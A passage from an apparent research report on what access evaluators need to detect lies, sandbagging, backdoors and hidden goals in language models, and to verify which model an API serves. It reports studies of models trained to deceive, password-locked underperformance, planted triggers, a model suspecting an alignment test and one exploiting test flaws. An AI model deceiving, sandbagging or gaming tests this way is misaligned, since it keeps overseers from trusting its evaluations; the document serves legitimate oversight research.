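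On average, more data did not make up for missing hidden layers. An auditor with text and logprobs from 3,000 transcripts reached 0.90, while one with a single hidden layer from 100 transcripts reached 0.92. The results varied widely by model. The hidden layer was far better for Qwen (0.983 against 0.884) and slightly better for Llama. The two were level for Gemma, and the larger set of transcripts was better for Mistral (0.883 against 0.849).

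These figures probably overstate the value of activations. Goyal and colleagues obtained the activations by running each transcript through the model with its system prompt included, so, as they acknowledge, the activations may partly reflect the instruction to deceive. That signal would be missing when a model lies without being told to. The text baseline is also weak, because the probe received only a compressed count of the words in each reply. The lies are false statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, so anyone with a reference book could identify nearly all of them.

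### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

An evaluator rarely has labelled examples of the lies that matter most. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

Logprobs did best on one of the three. A user who states a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking, and the model replies with one letter. The reply counts as a lie if the letter differs from the one the model gives in a neutral setting. These are the AUROCs with 3,000 training transcripts:

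| Model | Text | Text and logprobs | All hidden layers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.411 | 0.570 | 0.492 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.471 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.743 |

Goyal and colleagues suggest that eight general measures of confidence carry over to new situations, whereas a probe that uses thousands of activations learns details of the lies in its training set. Their results support this. Across all the unfamiliar lies, increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by 0.033 at the logprob level and lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 at every hidden level.

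However, low confidence may not be a sign of lying. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to pick a different letter when the wording changes, and it will give that letter a lower probability. The labels are also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) had another model check the Llama transcripts for this kind of lie, and that model disagreed with the recorded correct answer in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. The logprob result is therefore weak evidence, and only Qwen's score is high enough to be useful.

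The other unfamiliar lies were easier to detect with full access than with text. When models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, the AUROC rose from 0.405 with text to 0.678 with full access for Mistral and from 0.628 to 0.870 for Qwen, but only from 0.539 to 0.559 for Llama. When models misdescribed their own character, it rose from 0.725 to 0.806 for Llama and from 0.654 to 0.793 for Gemma.

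### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in a certain way and deny it. One version treats every user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite of what it said.

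Cooney and colleagues compared a logprob detector, based on an older method, with two activation probes. For the logprob detector, the evaluator waits until after the reply, then asks 50 yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects and subtracts the logprob of "no" from the logprob of "yes" for each. A classifier then looks for a pattern in the 50 differences, on the theory that a model answers such questions differently after lying. One activation probe reads the activations during the reply, and the other reads them as the model answers "Did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

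| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Activations at "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Logprobs and activations detected lies about equally well when the model was prompted to lie. On lies the model had been trained to tell, logprobs did no better than guessing at the chosen threshold, and activations remained more informative. The best detector, which scored 0.82, was another language model that read the transcript, including the reasoning. The comparison favours that detector because the researchers had selected lies that were evident from the reasoning.

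The logprob detector also failed when the secret came from a prompt, so training was not the only cause. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the same secret about gender this way, the detector scored only 0.51, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85.

Logprobs can detect lies better than activations. When activations from the same 50 answers replaced the 50 logprob differences, median accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The choice of question and how the classifier was trained mattered as much as the level of access.

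The logprob method also requires the model to answer the follow-up questions immediately, so Cooney and colleagues could not train it on models whose reasoning they could not switch off, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The same problem would arise with GPT-6 Astra even if OpenAI restored logprobs.

### Deliberate underperformance

Weight access has been the most useful kind of access for detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

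In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. The probes gave strong and consistent warnings about Cedar, an underperforming model that the auditors otherwise trusted, but the auditors didn't rely on them. The probes also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors had no good way to tell these from the correct warnings about Cedar.

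In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. They fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct solution to a test question, and its scores rose sharply across several tests, which revealed that it was sandbagging. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised the other sandbagging model's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed. But fine-tuning also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a rise in score does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' summary of techniques includes none based on output logprobs, so we can't tell from the game how well logprobs would have worked.

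Text alone can be enough to detect crude underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports on small models with prompts that told them to do badly on multiple-choice tests. The researchers expected scores below chance, since a model that recognises the right answer and avoids it should do worse than one that guesses, but they did not find this. Instead, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked the fifth option, E, 21 percentage points more often, which an evaluator could see by counting the answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), warns that a more capable model might not leave such a pattern.

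*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that probe results vary from model to model and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another. Better probes may eventually make activations more useful for finding lies and hidden behaviour.

### Planted triggers

Logprobs work best on backdoors, provided the evaluator has already found the trigger or seen its effect. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed that a backdoored model writes its planted text with abnormally high and steady confidence. Their detector tracks the probabilities of the last few tokens as the model writes and flags the text when they stay too high. It needs only the logprob of each chosen token, which even a narrow API can supply. Text that a model has memorised for innocent reasons would presumably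 look similar.

This protects users of a running system, but it helps less with testing before release, because the confident text appears only after someone sets off the backdoor. The search method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) has a similar limitation. It recovered the exact triggers planted in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but it started from the output logits, so it suits an investigator who has already recorded the bad output.

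*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) relaxes this condition for classifiers, which sort text into categories. Backdoored classifiers gave the correct category a much lower score than clean ones did when the input contained the real trigger. A varied set of candidate triggers could also produce abnormal scores, even without the exact trigger. Checking a classifier's few possible outputs is much easier than searching everything a chat model might write.

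Repeating queries is of little use if the evaluator doesn't know the backdoor's trigger. If each query has a probability p of setting off the backdoor, R independent queries find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. For p = 0.001, a thousand queries have a 63% chance of finding it. But *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that an ordinary prompt may never set off a backdoor that depends on context. It studies a text-only alternative that feeds the model's outputs back in as new inputs. Logprobs could measure a p as small as 0.001 directly, as in the rare-event methods described earlier, but only if the evaluator knew which output to score.

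Weights and activations can narrow the search for hidden behaviour. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) needs both. It scores each group of prompts by how unusual the model's behaviour is. One test model had a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. The method highlighted ordinary questions about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fictional series, from 518 groups. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together they pointed to the trigger.

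### Concealed goals

The best-known test of concealed goals is a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, and a team with only API access did not. This result, often cited as evidence for deeper access, does not show how much the weights contributed, because the successful team also had the training data. A developer could share that data without sharing the weights.

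A larger comparison suggests the opposite. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an automated investigator, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

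The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Similar tools that made the target write the user's next message, or finish an answer the investigator had started, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. These tools need no scores or activations, but they need control over the conversation format, which a commercial chat API may not allow.

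Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. The logit lens provided little benefit anywhere. None of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe used the logprobs of the model's output, so the value of logprobs for this task is still unknown.

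The investigator may also have used some of the evidence poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed useful clues in separate tests often failed to improve its guesses, because it used the tools too little or could not separate the clues from noise. A stronger investigator might get more information from activations.

Activations have done better on narrower questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On three tests with secret-keeping models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the trained models beat every earlier method that used internal access. On two of the three, they also matched or beat the best text-only method, which had the secret-keeping model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

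### Are logprobs the right request?

A short list of logprobs is probably too little for finding lies and hidden behaviour. It improved AUROC by a few hundredths over text alone in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, and it failed on the trained-in lies. Evaluators who want to catch lies have more reason to ask for activations, especially from a layer near the output. Those who suspect sandbagging have more reason to ask for permission to fine-tune the model, and those looking for concealed goals may gain more from controlling the conversation format than from any scores.

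The full distribution might substitute for activations, but none of these experiments tested this. Goyal and colleagues reduced the logprobs to eight numbers, while their probes kept 256 numbers from each hidden layer, so their comparison does not show what complete logprobs could do. The most helpful hidden layer was one or two layers before the end of the model. Full logits carry nearly the same information as the model's final internal vector, so they might provide much of the same benefit. Full logits would also expose the output layer, so a developer might not consider them a smaller concession than activations.

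With either kind of access, evaluators cannot yet judge confidently whether a single reply is a lie. On GLM 5.1, one of the strongest open models in the test by Cooney and colleagues, the best detector that did not read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If it caught 91% of lies and wrongly flagged 9% of honest replies, then in a set of 100,000 replies containing 100 lies, it would flag 91 lies and about 9,000 honest replies. Only about one flag in 100 would be correct. An evaluator could use such a detector to choose which transcripts to read, but not to certify that a model is honest.

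## Can an evaluator check which model is answering?

An evaluator can often tell when the model behind an API has changed, and can sometimes tell when a provider isn't serving the open-weight model it advertises. Checking which model a developer is serving is much harder when the weights are secret.

A test result describes only the model that the evaluator tested. It may no longer apply if the developer deploys a different model or updates the model during the test. A model's responses can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

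### Every model has its own output space

Finlayson and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that the small space containing a model's logit vectors also works as a signature, because two models are very unlikely to share the same one. In the toy model, pan's logit is exactly halfway between those of pot and bowl for every prompt. The logprobs follow the same rule, since −1.44 is halfway between −0.44 and −2.44. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would break this rule, because pan's logprob would be −1.20 and the halfway point −1.50. A model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 follows about 96,000 such independent rules.

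To use the signature, an evaluator collects at least as many full outputs as the model's width, then checks whether a new output is a weighted sum of them. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on copies of Pythia-70M saved at different points in training. An output from one copy was a weighted sum of that copy's other outputs, but not of outputs from the copies saved just before and after it.

The same method can suggest what kind of update a developer has made:

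| Scores for a fixed prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the output layer alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank amount | LoRA, a cheap form of further training that makes restricted changes to the weights |
| Changed | Changed | Full further training |

The LoRA row is only a proposal, because Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient way to recognise such updates to future work.

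The method also measures a model's width. In February 2024 the team collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, so the width is no more than about 4,650. The team guessed 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. For example, 504 bad outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. An evaluator who repeated the measurement later could tell if OpenAI had switched to a model of a different width.

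Finlayson and colleagues concluded that providers did not need to change their interfaces. They argued that a rival gains little from knowing a model's width, that full outputs only make known attacks cheaper, and that customers gain a way to hold providers to account. The claim about attacks looks weaker now that Nazir and colleagues have used the same property to recover many more hidden prompts. Despite that conclusion, providers have restricted access to the logprobs and logit bias that the check requires.

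### A signature that is harder to forge

Anyone who knows the toy model's rule can invent scores that satisfy it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second rule that outsiders would find much harder to copy. Most models rescale their last internal vector to a standard length, which places it on a sphere. The output layer stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, so every output lies on that ellipse.

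Suppose the toy model rescaled every internal vector to the length of (1, 1), so that the squares of its two entries always add up to 2. Let a be pot's logprob minus pan's, and b be pan's minus spoon's. The internal vector is then (b − a, a), so every output must satisfy

(b − a)² + a² = 2

The usual scores have a = 1 and b = 2, and they pass. Doubling all the gaps between the scores would keep pan halfway between pot and bowl, but the left side would be 8.

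Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse on four open models. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' linear spaces, as a forger would. The true source's outputs were still closest to its own ellipse by several orders of magnitude. The check needs the full scores for only one position and does not need the prompt.

To forge gpt-3.5-turbo's ellipse, an outsider would need about 10.8 million outputs, at a cost of roughly $150,000. The team also estimates that fitting the ellipse of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they cannot rule out a faster method.

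One proposal is for developers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party, who could then help settle disputes over whether a model wrote a harmful answer. However, someone could save genuine score vectors from many requests and join them into an answer the model never gave, and each position would still pass the check.

### Rankings identify a model without probabilities

In June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues showed that the order of the tokens alone, from most to least likely, can identify a model. In the toy model, pan always ranks between pot and bowl, while spoon can take any position, so only 8 of the 24 orders can occur. A ranking that started with pan, pot and bowl would rule the model out. The proportion of orders a model can produce shrinks very quickly as models grow. A model with 32,000 tokens and a width of 400 can produce about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ orders.

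The check requires a ranking from the API and the output layer of the suspected model. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, searches for an internal vector that would produce the ranking. If none exists, the suspected model is not the source. In a test of 100 rankings from Pythia 70M, a copy that had gone through one more training step could not have produced any of the full rankings, even though the step changed no weight by more than 0.000122. The check is therefore very sensitive to changes in the output layer, but a failed match doesn't mean the model's behaviour changed noticeably.

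To forge the signature, an attacker would have to find a matrix that can produce the same set of rankings. Finlayson and colleagues proved that finding one is NP-hard, so a method that did it efficiently in every case would also lead to efficient methods for many famous problems that have no known ones.

The proof uses models of width 2. Each token is then a point on a plane, the internal vector is a direction, and the model ranks tokens by how far they lie in that direction. As the direction turns through half a circle, neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap places one pair at a time until the order is reversed. Some sequences of swaps follow this pattern but match no arrangement of points, and the smallest example has five tokens. Mathematicians had already proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given sequence matches any arrangement. An efficient forger could decide this by trying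 to build a matrix for the sequence, so forgery must be NP-hard too.

This proof covers the worst case, and typical cases might be easier. In a trial with a random matrix of 128 tokens and width 64, the researchers fit a new matrix to 48 rankings in three of five attempts and usually failed with more than 50. They tested each successful fit on 2,000 further rankings, and none was possible under the new matrix. It is still unknown whether someone could forge a single ranking without forging the whole matrix.

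Rankings also leak information about a model's weights. Two tokens whose logits tend to rise and fall together also tend to move together in the ranking, so many rankings reveal roughly how the tokens' rows in the output layer relate to each other. Finlayson and colleagues arranged full rankings in a matrix and applied the singular value decomposition that Carlini and colleagues had used on logits. They recovered Pythia 70M's width and an approximation of its output layer, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, but the approximation was far too rough to forge the model's signature.

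Even if an API never displays a token ranking, an evaluator can recover it by repeatedly banning the top token, since each ban reveals the next token in order.

A developer could prevent the theft and keep the signature by limiting the list to the right length, k. With Pythia 70M, a list of about 370 tokens ruled out a close relative, trained on similar data, in half of the tests. The list had to exceed about 16,000 tokens before the stolen layer resembled the real one more closely than the relative's layer did. A k between these values would let an evaluator identify the model without revealing its weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest the cautious choice of setting k to the model's width, although this would make the width public.

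Even a list of 370 tokens is far longer than the 20 that some APIs offer, and larger models may need longer lists. In a single test, distinguishing Olmo 3 8B, an open model, from its instruction-trained version required k = 2,481. The calculation took about 30 minutes.

### Watching for changes

An evaluator with a short list of logprobs can't use these signatures, but can still monitor a model cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token and record the top logprobs. Because the scores vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers repeat the request, average each token's logprob, and calculate

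S = average over tokens of |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|

If the means for pot and pan moved from −0.44 and −1.44 to −0.50 and −1.30, S would be 0.10. To judge whether that is unusual, the researchers shuffle the earlier and later responses many times and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large.

On 290 altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of ordinary further training, though LoRA updates were harder to detect. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year. A test that compares samples of text had an AUROC of 0.670 and would cost $146 a year, while repeating 100 algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

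The team also monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Coverage is also a problem, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs.

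For APIs that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of 0, if one token is clearly more likely than the rest, the model returns it every time, so a small change to the model has no visible effect. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding and variation between servers make the model alternate between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can make it return the same one every time. To find such prompts, the evaluator sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer.

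The researchers found suitable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. In tests on open models, their method reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a changelog entry from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

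An evaluator could run either monitor during a long test and repeat the affected parts if the monitor detected a change. Neither would work on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't offer logprobs or a temperature setting. The text method also fails where reasoning is hidden, because it needs to see the first token the model writes. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead tries to verify a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that some services display.

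### Comparing an API with known weights

To check whether an API serves the advertised model, an evaluator also needs a reference copy. Anyone with enough computing power can run one if the model is open-weight.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers by counting the positions where a pair of answers has the same token. If answers match more often within each set than between the sets, the sets probably come from different distributions. With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for watermarked or quantized models (quantized models are stored at lower precision to save money). It detected every swap between model families and about 75% of swaps between similar Llama models. In summer 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights.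 Each audit cost less than $1.

A dishonest provider can weaken this test by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test did no better than chance when a quantized model answered 20% of requests. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style could not distinguish quantized models from the originals. Cai and colleagues judged logprobs the strongest evidence available from software, but these vary with hardware and a provider can withhold them.

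A newer test detects partial substitution without logprobs from the API. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the advertised model themselves and calculate how surprising each returned answer is to it:

z = (sum of actual surprise − sum of expected surprise) / √(sum of variances)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer, and a token's surprise is its logprob with the sign reversed. For a one-token answer of "spoon", the toy model gives z = 3.17, the Min-K%++ value from earlier with its sign reversed. An honest provider's choice of temperature affects all its answers, so the researchers first find the temperature that best centres the scores. They then count the answers with z above 3 and flag the provider if there are more than an honest provider's settings would explain.

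With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of 26 endpoints with no substitution, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. Under the same calibration, the test by Gao and colleagues never detected the 10% substitution. Neither did the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which targets partial substitution.

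Mei and colleagues had more trouble detecting substitutes that were closely related to the original model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, their test almost never detected it in long answers. The test also failed to flag endpoints with heavily quantized weights when the answers were short.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Changes tested | Result | Cost |
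|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | A short list of logprobs | Small changes to open models | AUROC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at temperature 0 | Small changes to open models | AUROC 0.90 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Model equality testing | Text and reference samples | Quantization and watermarks | 77.4% detected (median) | Under $1 per audit |
| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | 10% of requests substituted | At least 69% detected in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing |

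The last two methods need a reference that evaluators of closed models usually lack. A developer could supply one, but API-TAIL would need more than a short list of logprobs from it. When Mei and colleagues scored long answers using only the top 20 tokens at each position, detection fell from 69% to 8%.

### Could an evaluator notice altered scores?

An evaluator could detect careless changes to the scores, but a developer who knows the weights could alter them in ways that pass every check described here.

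The simplest check is to compare the probabilities an API reports with how often the model produces each token. Suppose the API reports a probability of 0.74 for the token "pot", but the model produces it 64% of the time at a temperature of 1. With 400 samples the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the 10-point gap would be obvious. This check does not work for rare tokens, because they hardly ever appear in the samples.

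An evaluator with full outputs and a reliable record of the output layer can use signatures to detect subtler changes. Adding random noise to the scores would move them out of the model's linear space, and stretching the gaps between them would move them off its ellipse. A top-20 list contains too few numbers for either check, because a model with thousands of internal dimensions could produce almost any 20 scores.

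The signatures are hard to forge without the weights, but the developer has the weights and can calculate valid scores for any internal vector. In the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the false response was the model's real response to a different input. Scores from a language model manipulated this way would carry a valid signature. The signatures also depend only on the last steps of the computation, so a developer could retrain the earlier layers without changing the signatures.

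A provider could also recognise the evaluator's prompts and use the advertised model, with its genuine logprobs, to answer only those prompts. A fixed prompt such as "x" is easy to recognise, so evaluators have good reason to send varied, ordinary prompts from accounts that the provider cannot link to them.

Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed record of the software they run. That software can check a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. An evaluator who trusts the hardware manufacturer could then confirm, without seeing the weights or logprobs, that customers get the tested model. In a test with a small Llama model, the trusted environment reduced total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. *IMMACULATE*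 (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by checking a small fraction of requests cryptographically, which reduced output by less than 1%.

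## What access do evaluators get today, and what do the rules require?

Evaluators of closed frontier models mostly work through an API, often with the safety filters switched off and sometimes with access to the model's reasoning. The main public accounts of this testing from 2025 and 2026 don't mention logprobs, and few are detailed enough to show whether developers withheld them or just didn't report them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for developers to give evaluators logits, but only "as appropriate".

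### What developers report giving

The best-known evaluators include METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend). Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used companies' survey answers and published reports to compare the access that eight developers gave outside testers.

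| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Black-box" API, filters off | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions through the API | Not stated |
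| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

A helpful-only model answers even harmful requests, so evaluators can see abilities that refusals would hide. Google and xAI allowed evaluators more requests than customers get, and Z.ai set no limit. Higher limits make it easier to replace logprobs with repeated sampling.

Some evaluators can also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations had direct access to the chain of thought. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5.

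Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why it is useful for evaluators to see a model's reasoning. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its deployment, then checked whether it would underperform. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control versions. Logprobs for the correct answers would probably not have revealed that suspicion.

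Reading the record of a test can also change a capability estimate. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers did not count successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

### Not granted, or not disclosed?

Most developers do not disclose whether they give evaluators access to logprobs. Several survey answers use identical wording, which suggests that companies chose from a fixed list of options. The term "helpful-only" describes which model the evaluator queried and does not specify whether the evaluator received logits or logprobs with the text.

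Google comes closest to saying that evaluators did not get logprobs, because its answer gives black-box access as the highest level granted. That is not conclusive, since some researchers call an API black-box even when it returns logprobs.

The public APIs for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned no logprobs, so evaluators would have needed a special arrangement to get them. Neither company has announced one in these accounts. Anyone could compute the logits of Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1 because the weights are public. Neither model's developer reported any external testing.

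An evaluator's silence about logprobs is weaker evidence that they lacked access, because confidentiality terms might prevent them from disclosing it. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the agreement's terms and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and evaluators need written approval before publishing work based on those models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

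Evaluators may also have had other priorities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, lists what it needs for good tests:

- a helpful-only version alongside the version for release
- the ability to turn safeguards on and off
- an API for fine-tuning
- regular technical discussions with the developer
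- enough time before release

The list includes fine-tuning but not logprobs. Including fine-tuning fits the evidence that further training can expose sandbagging. The institute also wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, since a developer who could see the tests could prepare for them.

### How long the access lasts

Many evaluators have had only a week or two to test a model before deployment. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published durations with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so individual entries may contain errors.

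| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
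| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | US CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests biological risks | 8 days |

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that three working days is enough to run only its lightest, automated tests. Its standard tests take one to two weeks, and its most thorough ones take several weeks. Apollo first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long, a problem that logprobs would not have solved.

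GPT-5 came closest to the 20 business days of access that the European code suggests. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before launch, but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether access continued until release. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI reported more than five weeks in a survey, which appears to contradict this finding, but it did not name its evaluators.

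### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and regulators can describe it in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access it adds | Suggested use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, reasoning, early and helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Minor updates and low-risk models | At least 20 business days |
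| AL2 | Logprobs of output tokens, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, safety-filter scores | Large jumps in capability | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full logits, activations and gradients, and training with a custom objective | Step changes in capability, especially when release depends on the results | Over 20 business days |

The levels also cover the information a developer gives evaluators. AL1 includes the system prompt and general facts about the training data, and AL3 adds a detailed breakdown of the data and full internal test reports.

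Logprobs therefore belong to AL2, but it is less clear where logits belong. Charnock and colleagues classify logits as grey-box, leave them out of AL2 and place "full access" to them in AL3. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels but puts logits at AL2.

An evaluator who received logprobs for the whole vocabulary under an AL2 agreement would effectively have AL3 logits. Agreements at any level should therefore state how many alternative tokens the API returns and whether the API scores text supplied by the evaluator.

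Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as the current state of the art. Their evidence for logprobs is an OpenAI source from 2023, and they also drew on features developers offered to the public. This evidence shows that AL2 is technically practical, which is their main claim, but not that an evaluator had logprobs for a recent model before release. They acknowledge that actual access may differ from what companies disclose. As of January 2026, they knew of no case of external evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

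### The case for deeper access

One argument for deeper access is that black-box auditors can miss dangers. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that these auditors can test only a limited number of inputs, which they choose partly based on their own assumptions, and can misjudge what caused a behaviour. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access can also correct overestimates, because evaluators who understand the model and can rerun tests are less likely to mistake an error for a dangerous ability.

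Charnock and colleagues also suggest that logprobs could partly make up for a short testing period, because evaluators who have them need fewer samples. This would help little with models that reason before answering. They also note that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access well. If a developer offered activations for only three days, the offer might do more to make the test sound thorough than to improve it.

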